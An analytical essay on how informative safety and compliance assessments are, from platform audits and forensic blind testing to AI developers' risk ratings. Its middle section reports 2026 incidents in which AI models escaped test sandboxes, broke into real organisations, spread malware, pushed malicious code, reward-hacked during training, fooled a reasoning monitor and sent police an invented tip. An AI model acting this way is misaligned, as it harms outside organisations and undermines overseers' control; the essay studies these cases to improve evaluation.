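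On 5 December 2025, shortly after the second reports appeared, the Commission fined X €120 million over its advertising transparency and its misleading verification badges. BDO had withheld judgement where the Commission was investigating, so the fine doesn't prove that it overlooked those breaches. But a reader who counted the negative conclusions on individual obligations would have found none, even though X was about to be fined.

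The auditors treated open investigations inconsistently in their overall opinions. BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations, while EY gave no overall opinion on Facebook and Instagram for the same reason.

The share of negative conclusions on single obligations fell from 11% to 6% between the two rounds, which KPMG describes as steady improvement. Some of the improvement is probably real, because platforms had a year to fix what auditors had found. But four new services joined, and auditors may have become more lenient, as with the PCAOB's recent results. Wikipedia rose from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any service. Part of that rise is an artefact of counting, because its auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law and KPMG counted it once for every obligation in the article.

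### The allegations against Delve

Companies that sell software, including AI start-ups, often have to show customers a security report called SOC 2. For the report, an accountant examines how the company protects data and gives an opinion on its controls. Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, sold software to help companies get these reports quickly.

The anonymous post *Delve* (DeepDelver, March 2026) accused the company Delve of producing fake evidence and writing conclusions that audit firms merely signed. WeMoral writes in *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the same typing error, but it presents the allegations as fact and is a weak source for them.

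Delve disputes the claims. Inc. reports that Delve attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, and according to Infinity Compliance, its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the allegations "falsified" and "AI-generated". Some clients announced they were moving to other providers. WeMoral adds that the start-up investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve and that a class action followed. Neither event shows that the allegations are true.

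The number of similar reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because such reports contain a lot of standard wording and hundreds of small companies using the same software may well have similar controls. Matching text would be stronger evidence in sections that should differ, such as the descriptions of each client's systems and the results of the auditor's tests. If the auditors did sign whatever they received, customers would have learned nothing from a clean report. To find out, an investigator could pick clients at random and check whether the controls described in their reports existed.

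### What frontier developers disclose

The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly publish their own assessments, and readers often can't tell how strong the evidence is. Kaur checked whether nine public disclosures from these companies reported how many trials the testers ran and how many ended in harm, the two numbers needed to calculate a harm rate. Only one result in the nine documents included both exact numbers. None of the documents gave enough information to judge how independent the trials were, such as how many prompts were rewordings of the same request.

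Without the number of trials, a reader can't work out the upper bound on the harm rate that a clean result supports. A 99% refusal rate has the same problem. With 100 prompts, the 95% interval for the harm rate runs from almost zero to 5.4%, while with 10,000 prompts it runs from 0.8% to 1.2%.

Kaur also writes that laboratories routinely build positive controls for dangerous capabilities but almost never publish how often their tests detect these controls. Readers would learn more from that detection rate than from a longer list of benchmarks.

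Kaur describes her review as preliminary, and nine documents are a small sample. A developer that reported its results poorly may still have tested well, for example by running 10,000 well-chosen trials and publishing only one rounded percentage. Kaur thinks developers already have most of the missing numbers, so they could publish them without running new tests. Until they do, outsiders can't tell a careful assessment from a careless one if both report the same percentage.

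### Low grades from outside the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades developers much less generously than they grade themselves. For its *AI Safety Index*, outside experts grade each company from A to F in six areas, using public documents and the company's answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ overall, the highest grade among the eight companies. Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five were in the D range. No company got more than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI that humans can't control.

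These grades show that the experts were willing to criticise, which a list of passes would not show. Strict grading doesn't by itself show that they could distinguish between companies, since a grader could give every company a D without reading anything. The index does give companies different grades, so the experts were responding to something, but part of that must be disclosure, since they worked from documents. A company that publishes a detailed safety plan gives them more to reward than a company that does the same work in private. The index also grades companies, and a company with a good policy can still release an unsafe model.

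Showing that the grades track safety would require comparing them with something the experts didn't see, such as later failures or the results of outside tests. With only eight companies, this could take years. If two of them later had serious failures, the probability that they would be the two with the lowest grades by chance is 1 in 28. Such a match would be fairly good evidence for the index if failures were equally likely to come to light at every company. They probably aren't, because the largest developers have more users, and a company that investigates its own incidents and publishes the results will appear to have more of them.

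## Case reports: the incidents of 2026 set beside earlier assessments

In 2026, it came to light that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The Future of Life Institute had given both companies the same grade, higher than any other company it graded. The incidents are only weak evidence against the grades, since companies differ in how hard they look for such incidents. But Anthropic had also published ratings of the risk from its own models, so readers can compare those ratings with how the models behaved.

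### What the ratings claimed

Anthropic's reports rate the risk that a model will contribute to a catastrophe by acting harmfully on its own. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covered the models in use that summer. The *Sabotage Risk Report* covered Claude Opus 4.6, and the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that only selected customers could use. The misalignment section of the *Risk Report* (2026) mainly covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2.

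| Published | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

The harms in question are very large. A model working inside an AI company might, for instance, sabotage safety research or tamper with the training data of later models. Anthropic's April report illustrates the scale with the example of raising the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least half. Breaking into one company's database is far below that scale.

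For Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that its training was unlikely to produce a model with lasting dangerous goals, that its tests had found no sign of such goals, and that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding them. It admitted that its case was weaker for misbehaviour that appears only in particular situations, because that case depended on which situations it had tested. In April it called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but noted that the model sometimes took concerning actions to get round obstacles. What went wrong later fits both caveats quite well.

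METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed the Opus 4.6 report in March and agreed with the rating. Its main disagreement was about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment tests. METR thought the results might have been weakened by the model recognising that it was being tested, and it pointed to some mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It also said it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

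### The break-ins

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the agents were trying to get the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. The agents were internal, so a system card for a released model wouldn't necessarily have described them.

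Such behaviour was already public knowledge. In May, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by escaping from test environments. However, the list gave no rate, so nobody could have used it to forecast how often this would happen.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. In each test, the model had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error at an outside testing partner had left the connection open.

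Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target in four separate runs, and reached a database with several hundred rows of data. Mythos 5 released malware that ran on 15 outside systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model then entered that company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

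To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent for its first search, which missed a fourth incident. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found transcripts the agent had missed, from other runs that turned out to have had internet access. They included a January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. A major incident had therefore already happened when METR took some comfort in March from the lack of them. METR was referring to public use of the finished model, so a break-in by an early version in a test doesn't directly contradict it, but a lack of known incidents is only reassuring if someone has looked for them.

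Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The four served as positive controls, but finding all four is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 47%, by the method used earlier for clean results. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like before it began. Planting disguised records of other break-ins among the transcripts would be a harder test.

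### How the explanation changed

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had false information about their surroundings. It also noted that only the newest of the three models stopped when it recognised a real target, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes a critic who says the company also blamed the misconfiguration in a letter to Congress and later walked this back.

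By September, Anthropic had revised its view. Its researchers had restarted the models from various points in the records, sometimes after changing the evidence the models saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking as the signs of a real target became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were clues that the attack was unauthorised. The research model, which had seemed the best behaved, continued its attack in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

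Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. In July it had singled out Opus 4.7 as the only model to continue after recognising that a system was real, but it was now most worried about Mythos 5. One or a few runs per model had not been enough to rank the models.

### Why the tests before release gave no warning

Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits didn't reveal misalignment this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. When it later built one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

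At that rate, two runs would have had a 96% chance of exposing the behaviour. In the July search, six of the 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, were part of the three break-ins. A tester who sampled at random from that mixture of models and tasks would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. This supports Kaur's argument that a better procedure can be more useful than a longer list of prompts. However, the right test is much easier to design once testers know from the incident what to look for.

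A good result on an older test can also mislead. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs of one fictional scenario. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that several later models never did so in the original test. Anthropic cautioned that prior knowledge of the test might have influenced those results, and that the results didn't guarantee safety in other situations.

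### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) caught a similar problem while it was still testing the models. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off some safety filters to see what they could do. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that, in the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The developer rejected the code, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

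AISI's published counts allow a comparison that isn't possible for the break-ins at Anthropic. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper as reporting 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts at two cyber challenges, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. Ten runs had unsanctioned actions in total, including only one of the other 79.

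If the 43 runs were independent, the 95% interval for Mythos 5 would be about 10% to 36%. The runs covered only two challenges, so the real uncertainty is greater. But chance alone would put nine or more of the ten affected runs in the Mythos 5 group less than one time in 1,000, which is fairly good evidence that Mythos 5 behaved worse than the other models under these conditions.

The discovery came from monitoring the network, and a tester who recorded only whether the models solved the challenges might have missed it. AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests. It is also adding live monitoring and finer network controls, and has scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

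### Other findings that changed what developers did

Anthropic also acted on its own findings. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models after the July incidents and resumed them under new rules for its testing partners. It also paused, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards.

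Anthropic made some corrections before the incidents. In February, it noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly, so it discarded three days of training and changed the tasks responsible. In April, it froze its training tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them as faulty, and reinstated those only after repairing them. A pass rate for finished models would not show any of these corrections. Even with these checks, staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left flawed tasks in use.

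Anthropic later tested whether its monitors would have caught the three main break-ins. It reports that its new live monitors catch such behaviour reliably, and that the cyber filters on its Fable 5 release would have blocked all three. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because it too accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated. Three incidents are too few to estimate what share of such incidents the monitors would catch, and they can't show how often the monitors raise false alarms on ordinary work.

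Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company has no plans to release Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than Mythos 5. But Model 2 hadn't been through the full set of pre-release tests, so the lack of a planned release isn't evidence that it failed a safety test.

Further incidents emerged in October. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved murder while demonstrating how to use websites. The message went to spam. The model's instructions had ruled out several sensitive actions but hadn't mentioned submitting forms. Anthropic responded by restricting internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its controls worked.

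David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's major launches, resigned in October and said that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes his statement at length. Robinson was in a good position to judge how carefully OpenAI worked, but his complaint is about culture and doesn't identify a test result that was wrong.

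### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its rating in August because of recent disclosures about cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" to reflect its uncertainty. A review of the draft by Mythos 5, which Anthropic published with the report, shows that senior staff disagreed about the change. The review also criticised Anthropic for being too reassuring in one section and for removing an informative incident.

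The new rating could not be based on a full analysis of the AISI runs. Anthropic's September assessment still listed that work as planned, and the company published it on 23 October. The August report was therefore a provisional response to incidents that Anthropic was still investigating.

Anthropic also corrected an earlier risk rating for chemical and biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The February report rated the risk "very low" without considering these platforms, and Anthropic now says the rating should have been "low".

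To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything that people had typed during those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is less reassuring if Sonnet 5 missed many harmful conversations, and Anthropic could estimate how many it missed by having experts read a random sample of those it didn't flag. The original mistake was that the February report left out a place where people were using the model without filters, which had nothing to do with how well anyone tested the model.

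METR's later reviews broadly support the August ratings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers could not independently check its facts. According to thezvi's summary, METR questions the method but agrees that the risk is low.

METR had far more access for its work on how quickly AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July, but says it is plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".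 This disagreement matters even if the risk was low, because an early-warning threshold is supposed to prompt action before the risk becomes high.

Neither review covers the break-ins in detail. METR agreed in September to investigate those separately, with access to Anthropic's staff and to a wide range of transcripts.

### Whether the incidents refute the ratings

Nobody can check a rating of catastrophic risk just by waiting. Suppose "very low" meant a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year and "low" meant 1 in 100. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe would be 99% under the first rating and 90% under the second. The likelihood ratio is 0.91, so ten such years would barely help decide between the ratings.

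The incidents are more useful for judging the arguments behind the ratings than the ratings themselves. They do little to weaken the claim that Claude models have no lasting dangerous goals. Anthropic found that the models had kept to their assigned tasks, and it found no attempt to coordinate with other agents or evade oversight. These findings are limited because Anthropic was assessing its own models and relied partly on the models' written reasoning.

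The other arguments fared worse. Anthropic's tests had failed to reveal how far Mythos 5 would go to complete a task, the kind of gap METR suspected in March. Anthropic had also argued that dangerous goals in earlier models would probably have produced warning signs. Yet the company did not notice the January break-in for about seven months, so serious misbehaviour could escape its attention. The April report counted the isolation of test environments among Anthropic's safeguards, but the company later admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence in those tests.

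A reader who accepted "very low" because of these arguments should now be less sure of it, but need not conclude that the risk is high. Anthropic's move to "low" seems reasonable, although it's hard to say how large a change it was because neither term has a number attached.

Anthropic's defenders can also point out that its usual cyber safeguards were off and that the models' task was to attack something. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often a customer's coding assistant would break into a company. This defence is weaker for Mythos 5, because Anthropic offers that model without those safeguards to invited organisations for defensive security work. The test conditions were closer to how those organisations use it.

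### Whether the assessments ranked the models correctly

A useful assessment should rank more dangerous models above less dangerous ones, even if nobody can check the absolute level of risk. The ratings rose from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview and again to Mythos 5, and Anthropic's later tests found Mythos 5 the most willing to cause harm. But the August rating came after the incidents and was partly a response to them, so it doesn't count as a prediction.

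The only ranking in these reports that clearly predates the incidents placed Mythos Preview above Opus 4.6 in risk. The incidents don't settle whether that was right. An early version of Opus 4.6 was responsible for one break-in and Mythos Preview for none, but Opus 4.6 may simply have had more runs with an open connection. Anthropic also thought Mythos Preview was riskier despite being better aligned, because it was more capable and worked with less supervision. A count of misdeeds could therefore rank the two models differently from a sound estimate of their risk.

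There is better evidence about later models. In the exercise based on the Mythos 5 break-in, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved harmfully about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. A later Anthropic test, Siren, put six models in environments with a deliberate security flaw and placed something useful outside them. According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, Mythos 5 misused what it found in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and the four newest models in 0.6% to 1.6%.

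Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of being evaluated (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Siren's results give some support to both explanations. Misuse by the newest Mythos model declined during its training, but the four newest models mentioned in 43% to 67% of scenarios that they might be in a test, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models.

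A rough calculation suggests that these mentions can't explain the whole improvement. If Mythos 5 misbehaved only in scenarios where it didn't mention a test, its rate in those scenarios would be at least 36% (25.8% divided by 0.71). A model that mentioned a test 67% of the time, but otherwise behaved like Mythos 5, would still misuse what it found in about 12% of all scenarios, whereas the highest rate among the newest models was 1.6%. The rest of the improvement may come from training, or from the models recognizing tests without saying so.

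Siren can't rank the newest models against each other. If the six models shared its 1,700 or so scenarios equally, each faced about 280, so a rate of 0.6% would be about two cases and a rate of 1.6% would be four or five. Reliably detecting a gap that small would take around 1,700 scenarios per model. Exame reports that researchers who ran another set of simulations similarly warned that 20 runs per model couldn't support a general safety ranking.

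### Records that would settle it

METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. That would help explain individual failures, but judging the assessments would also require records of the runs in which nothing went wrong.

For each run, a developer could record the model version, the task, whether the task had a permitted solution, which safeguards were on and whether the model could reach the internet. Anthropic's first search missed some runs with internet access, including the January break-in, and a log of each run's actual network access would have made them easier to find. With a complete log, one could calculate how often each model misbehaved under the same conditions, so a company that ran more tests would not look worse just because it had more incidents to report.

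The predictions need to be just as specific. Before a release, a developer could state the probability that the model will act against an outside system in the next 1,000 cybersecurity runs, with and without safeguards. Someone outside the team could then run the tests, including scenarios the developer hadn't seen, and publish the results beside the forecasts. If the models with the highest forecasts repeatedly misbehaved most, this would show that the assessments can rank models, at least for this kind of harm.

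## Test designs meant to make a pass informative

Comparing forecasts with incidents can take years, and by then people are using the model. Reviewers can find out sooner how often they miss a fault by running the same review on models whose faults, if any, they already know.

### Results for known-unsafe and known-safe models

In this design, the reviewer runs the same tests on the new model, a positive control and a clean control, then publishes how often the tests flagged each control. Readers can then judge whether the new model's clean result came from a sensitive test or from one that rarely finds anything.

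Kaur has drawn up a reporting template for this purpose, which a developer would complete for each model and each type of harm. These are its main fields:

| Field | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Harm and method | The type of harm, the threat it represents, and whether testers used fixed prompts or an adaptive campaign |
| Trials and failures | Exact counts of both, in the same unit |
| Dependence | The number of answers sampled per prompt, and how alike the results were for related prompts |
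| Upper bound | The highest harm rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence |
| Detection rates | How often the method drew out the harm from a named positive control (q1) and from an acceptable model (q0) |
| Strength of evidence | The likelihood ratio of the result |
| Threshold | The likelihood ratio needed for release, and the costs and starting odds behind it |
| Coverage | How far the test prompts differ from real use, and how the model handles rewordings and unfamiliar attacks |
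| Claim | The strongest claim that these numbers support |

Developers already have the counts, but q0 is harder to obtain, so they may enter an upper bound instead. If a harm may be too rare for any feasible test to detect, the developer would say so and name the other evidence it relies on.

A developer could also make a weak test look sensitive by choosing an easy positive control, such as an abliterated model (one modified to stop refusing requests). Using several controls, from obvious to subtle, would make this harder, as would letting an outsider choose them.

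Developers should publish the two detection rates separately, because a single combined number can mislead. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) gives an example from airport security. When 31 screeners followed an instruction to flag bags more readily, two popular combined measures of their performance fell, although their ability to recognise weapons presumably hadn't changed.

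### Faults planted in an auditor's ordinary work

Auditors who know that someone is scoring them may work more carefully than usual. A regulator could avoid this by mixing altered models into an auditor's ordinary assignments without saying which ones are altered.

Suppose the regulator plants 20 faulty models and the auditor finds 16. The estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 94%. If the auditor finds all 20, the one-sided 95% lower bound is 86%.

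If the auditor who found 16 also wrongly flags one of 20 clean models, a pass from this auditor has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.95, or 0.21, and lowers the estimated probability that a model is unsafe from 10% to 2.3%. At the unfavourable ends of both 95% intervals (a sensitivity of 56% and a false-positive rate of 25%), the ratio is 0.58 and the probability falls only to about 6%. Testing an auditor on 20 models of each kind can therefore reveal that the auditor is useless, but the sample is too small to distinguish a good auditor from a mediocre one.

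Forensic laboratories have used this method. In a 1977 study, American laboratories produced more false positives and more false negatives on samples that looked like routine work than on samples they knew were tests. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) cite that study in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, which describes a programme at the Houston Forensic Science Center. The center's quality staff submit evidence from invented crimes, using real police case numbers and the names of officers who have agreed to help. By 2018, they aimed to plant cases equal to 5% of each section's caseload.

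Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, the laboratory completed 901 planted cases and rated every one satisfactory. Analysts recognised 51 as tests, and another 40 were repeat examinations that the examiners knew about. Staff apparently took the remaining 810 for real work. If those 810 were all alike, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.37%. But they came from very different kinds of work, and only ten were in digital forensics, where the upper bound is 26%.

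The perfect pass rate also depended on what counted as satisfactory. In one case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for a fingerprint examination and went ahead with the drug analysis. The laboratory added another check to prevent this, but no failure appears in the results, so the pass rate doesn't show that the programme helped the laboratory correct a mistake.

Scoring matters even more in firearms work, where examiners judge whether the same gun fired two bullets or cartridge cases. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports no false matches and no false exclusions in 51 planted cases. But examiners could answer "inconclusive", which the laboratory accepts if the marks are poor enough to justify it. They gave this answer for 31% of same-gun comparisons and 74% of different-gun comparisons, so they ruled out a match in only 26%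 of the comparisons where the guns were different.

An inconclusive answer was 2.4 times as likely when the guns were different, so it is some evidence against a match, even though it sounds neutral. The laboratory had chosen hard cases, so these rates don't describe its ordinary work. Still, an AI auditor who can decline to reach a conclusion could avoid every recorded error by doing so. A regulator should therefore count each planted fault the auditor declined to judge as missed, and publish the number of such cases separately.

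Keeping the cases secret took practice. Houston's analysts recognised some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer, and one because the gun came from the laboratory's own collection. The laboratory now gives analysts a Starbucks gift card for spotting a planted case, fines them $1 for a wrong guess, and uses their reasons to improve later cases. Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff.

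AI auditors may have too few assignments for this to work well. At Houston's rate of 5%, an auditor would need 400 assignments to receive 20 planted models. A regulator could plant them more often, but auditors would then come to expect faults. The method is better suited to work that comes in many small pieces, such as checking transcripts for misbehaviour, than to audits of whole models.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

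Airports plant threats far more often. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied a system that inserts stored images of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' belongings. At the airport they examined, screeners found 88% of these threats. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

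The planted images probably also make screeners better at finding threats. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. At 2%, they also looked at fewer objects in each image and raised fewer false alarms. If AI auditors behave similarly, planting faults would keep them alert, but a regulator that stopped planting faults could not assume that auditors would still find the same share of real ones.

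The main objection to planted faults is that they may not resemble natural ones. When Riz à Porta and colleagues had screeners rate 600 of the airport's images, 34% looked unrealistic. In some, the weapon lay in plain view where no terrorist would put it, or seemed to pass through another object. The share was 65% for threats placed among loose items in a tray, but only 8% for those inside a bag. The researchers think unrealistic threats are easier to spot, so the 88% probably overstates the share of real threats screeners would find.

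Planted threats can still help rank screeners, since those who find more of them also do better on a certification test. But that test doesn't record how often screeners find real bombs, so the ranking could also be partly wrong.

AI auditors' success rates on AuditBench depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. A test with easy planted faults can identify clearly inadequate auditors, but those who pass may still miss natural faults.

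Houston made its cases more realistic by replacing purchased drug samples, which didn't look like street drugs, with seized drugs that the police were about to destroy. A regulator could similarly test auditors with an early version of a model that the developer later retrained because of a real fault. This would work only if the fault was not yet public, because auditors could otherwise look it up.

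### Thresholds and decisions fixed before testing

Even when a test has a good detection rate, someone has to decide how strong the evidence must be before a model is released. A developer who decides this after seeing the results can choose a threshold that the model meets, or repeat the test until the model passes. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing a test. If the developer runs the test five times independently and publishes only the best result, the chance of a published pass is 67%.

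Kaur therefore recommends that developers publish their test plans in advance. Each plan would state which harms the testers will look for, how rare a harm they need to detect, how they will sample, and which results will permit release. She bases this recommendation on the reasoning above and the example of drug trials, not on a comparison of AI evaluations with and without such plans.

If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the starting odds that the model is unsafe are O₀, a clean result justifies release when its likelihood ratio is no higher than

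1/(L × O₀)

People who agree about the losses can still disagree about the threshold. With an L of 100 and a harm rate of 1 in 100, a regulator who starts with a 10% chance that the model is unsafe needs about 480 clean prompts, as calculated earlier. A developer who starts at 1% needs two. The formula can't determine which starting estimate is right, but publishing both before the test would show what the dispute is about.

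The plan should also state what follows from each result, such as release, restricted access or more testing. It should cover inconclusive results too, or a developer could treat them as passes.

Attaching decisions to results can make a review more effective, as in Gujarat, but it can also discourage reviewers from reporting bad results, as in American schools. Having one group measure and another apply a preset rule might help, but the first group would still know what a bad result leads to.

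### Repetition by a second team

A second team can catch faults that the first missed. Suppose each team is as good as reviewer A, with a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If their errors are independent and a flag from either team counts, together they catch 84% of unsafe systems and wrongly flag 9.75% of safe ones. If both teams miss the same unsafe systems, together they still catch only 60%.

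Planting faults in models can show whether two audit teams tend to miss the same ones. If both teams examine the same 20 faulty models and each misses four, independent misses would overlap on about one model. Missing the same four would mean that the teams share a blind spot, perhaps because they use the same tools.

The second team also should not see the first team's conclusions. When Houston's firearms examiners repeated an examination without knowing the first result, they initially disagreed with it in eight of 40 cases. Under the usual procedure, the second examiner can see the first one's notes. Among planted cases from 2018, when the laboratory's current policy on disagreements began, to mid-2021, Neuman and colleagues found only one with a recorded disagreement over a match. The comparison is imperfect because the cases differed, but it suggests that examiners defer to a conclusion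 they have already seen.

Houston's examiners settled all eight disagreements by discussion. Their agreement doesn't show that the answers were right, and someone who saw only the final report wouldn't know that two experts had disagreed about the evidence. Reviewers of AI systems who work this way should publish both initial verdicts. They should also use different test material, since a developer may have trained its model on the first set. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep private collections of tests for this purpose.

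### Comparisons and grades

Gautam and colleagues report the difference between two models' scores instead of a pass or fail. If a judge model is too harsh on both, much of that error cancels out. The auditor model's effect doesn't cancel in the same way, because some auditors widen or narrow the gap. A fair comparison therefore requires the same scenarios, scoring rule, auditor, judge and number of runs for both models.

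Developers could compare each new model with its predecessor, whose record in use they already know. They would then not have to define "safe" in absolute terms, but safety could still decline gradually. If each release is allowed a harm rate up to 10% higher than the one before, ten releases could raise the rate 2.6-fold. Also comparing every release with one fixed older model would reveal this decline, if the tests are large enough.

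Grades give more information than a single verdict, but averaging them can hide severe failures. In SimpleAudit, a model that gets the second-best grade in every scenario scores 75 out of 100. So does a model that gets the best grade in three-quarters of scenarios and the worst grade in the rest. Gautam and colleagues therefore report the share of worst-grade results separately. They also give confidence intervals based on repeated runs.

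These intervals show how much a score would vary if the same reviewers repeated the test, but not whether the reviewers are too lenient. A finer scale doesn't correct leniency, as the American teacher ratings showed.

### Requiring a set share to fail

Some companies have tried to prevent lenient grading by fixing the share of employees who must receive each grade. At General Electric, for example, managers had to rate 20% of employees as top performers, 70% as average and 10% as poor (Loberg, Nüesch and Foege, 2021, *Forced distribution rating systems and team collaboration*).

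Requiring reviewers to fail a fixed share of systems doesn't ensure that they fail the right ones. If exactly 10 of 100 AI systems must fail and only 2 are defective, at least 8 sound systems fail, even if the reviewer ranks all 100 perfectly. If 30 are defective, at least 20 of them pass. The pass rate is 90% in both cases, so it no longer indicates how common defects are.

Applying the quota within groups makes the errors worse. Suppose five developers each submit 20 systems, and two from each must fail. If one developer made all ten defective systems, eight of them pass and eight sound systems from the other developers fail. In a simulation of company teams, McEntire (2025, *Tournament-Based Performance Evaluation and Systematic Misallocation*) found that ranking people within teams systematically misclassifies them, however well managers carry it out.

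Experiments on staff appraisal mostly measured how hard people worked, not whether the ratings were correct. *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution* reports that productivity was about 6% to 12% higher when supervisors had to give different grades. The benefit was less clear among workers who had first been graded without this rule, and the rule did harm when workers could sabotage each other.

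Loberg and colleagues ran three experiments with groups of three workers and a supervisor. Forced grading made people faster at sorting cards alone but slower when they worked as a team. In the third experiment, each worker had different information about something the team had to predict. Under forced grading, workers shared less of this information and their predictions were less accurate. AI developers might share fewer safety findings if a rival's failure made their own models more likely to pass, although an experiment on individual workers is only weak evidence about companies.

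Fixed quotas may do more good at first than later. Newswise reports a simulation in which dismissing a set share of low performers every year improved a company's workforce, but by less as time went on. The gains presumably shrank because the people dismissed later were not much worse than their replacements. *A new hope for rank and yank* reports another simulation, in which a probation period before dismissal preserved some of the gains.

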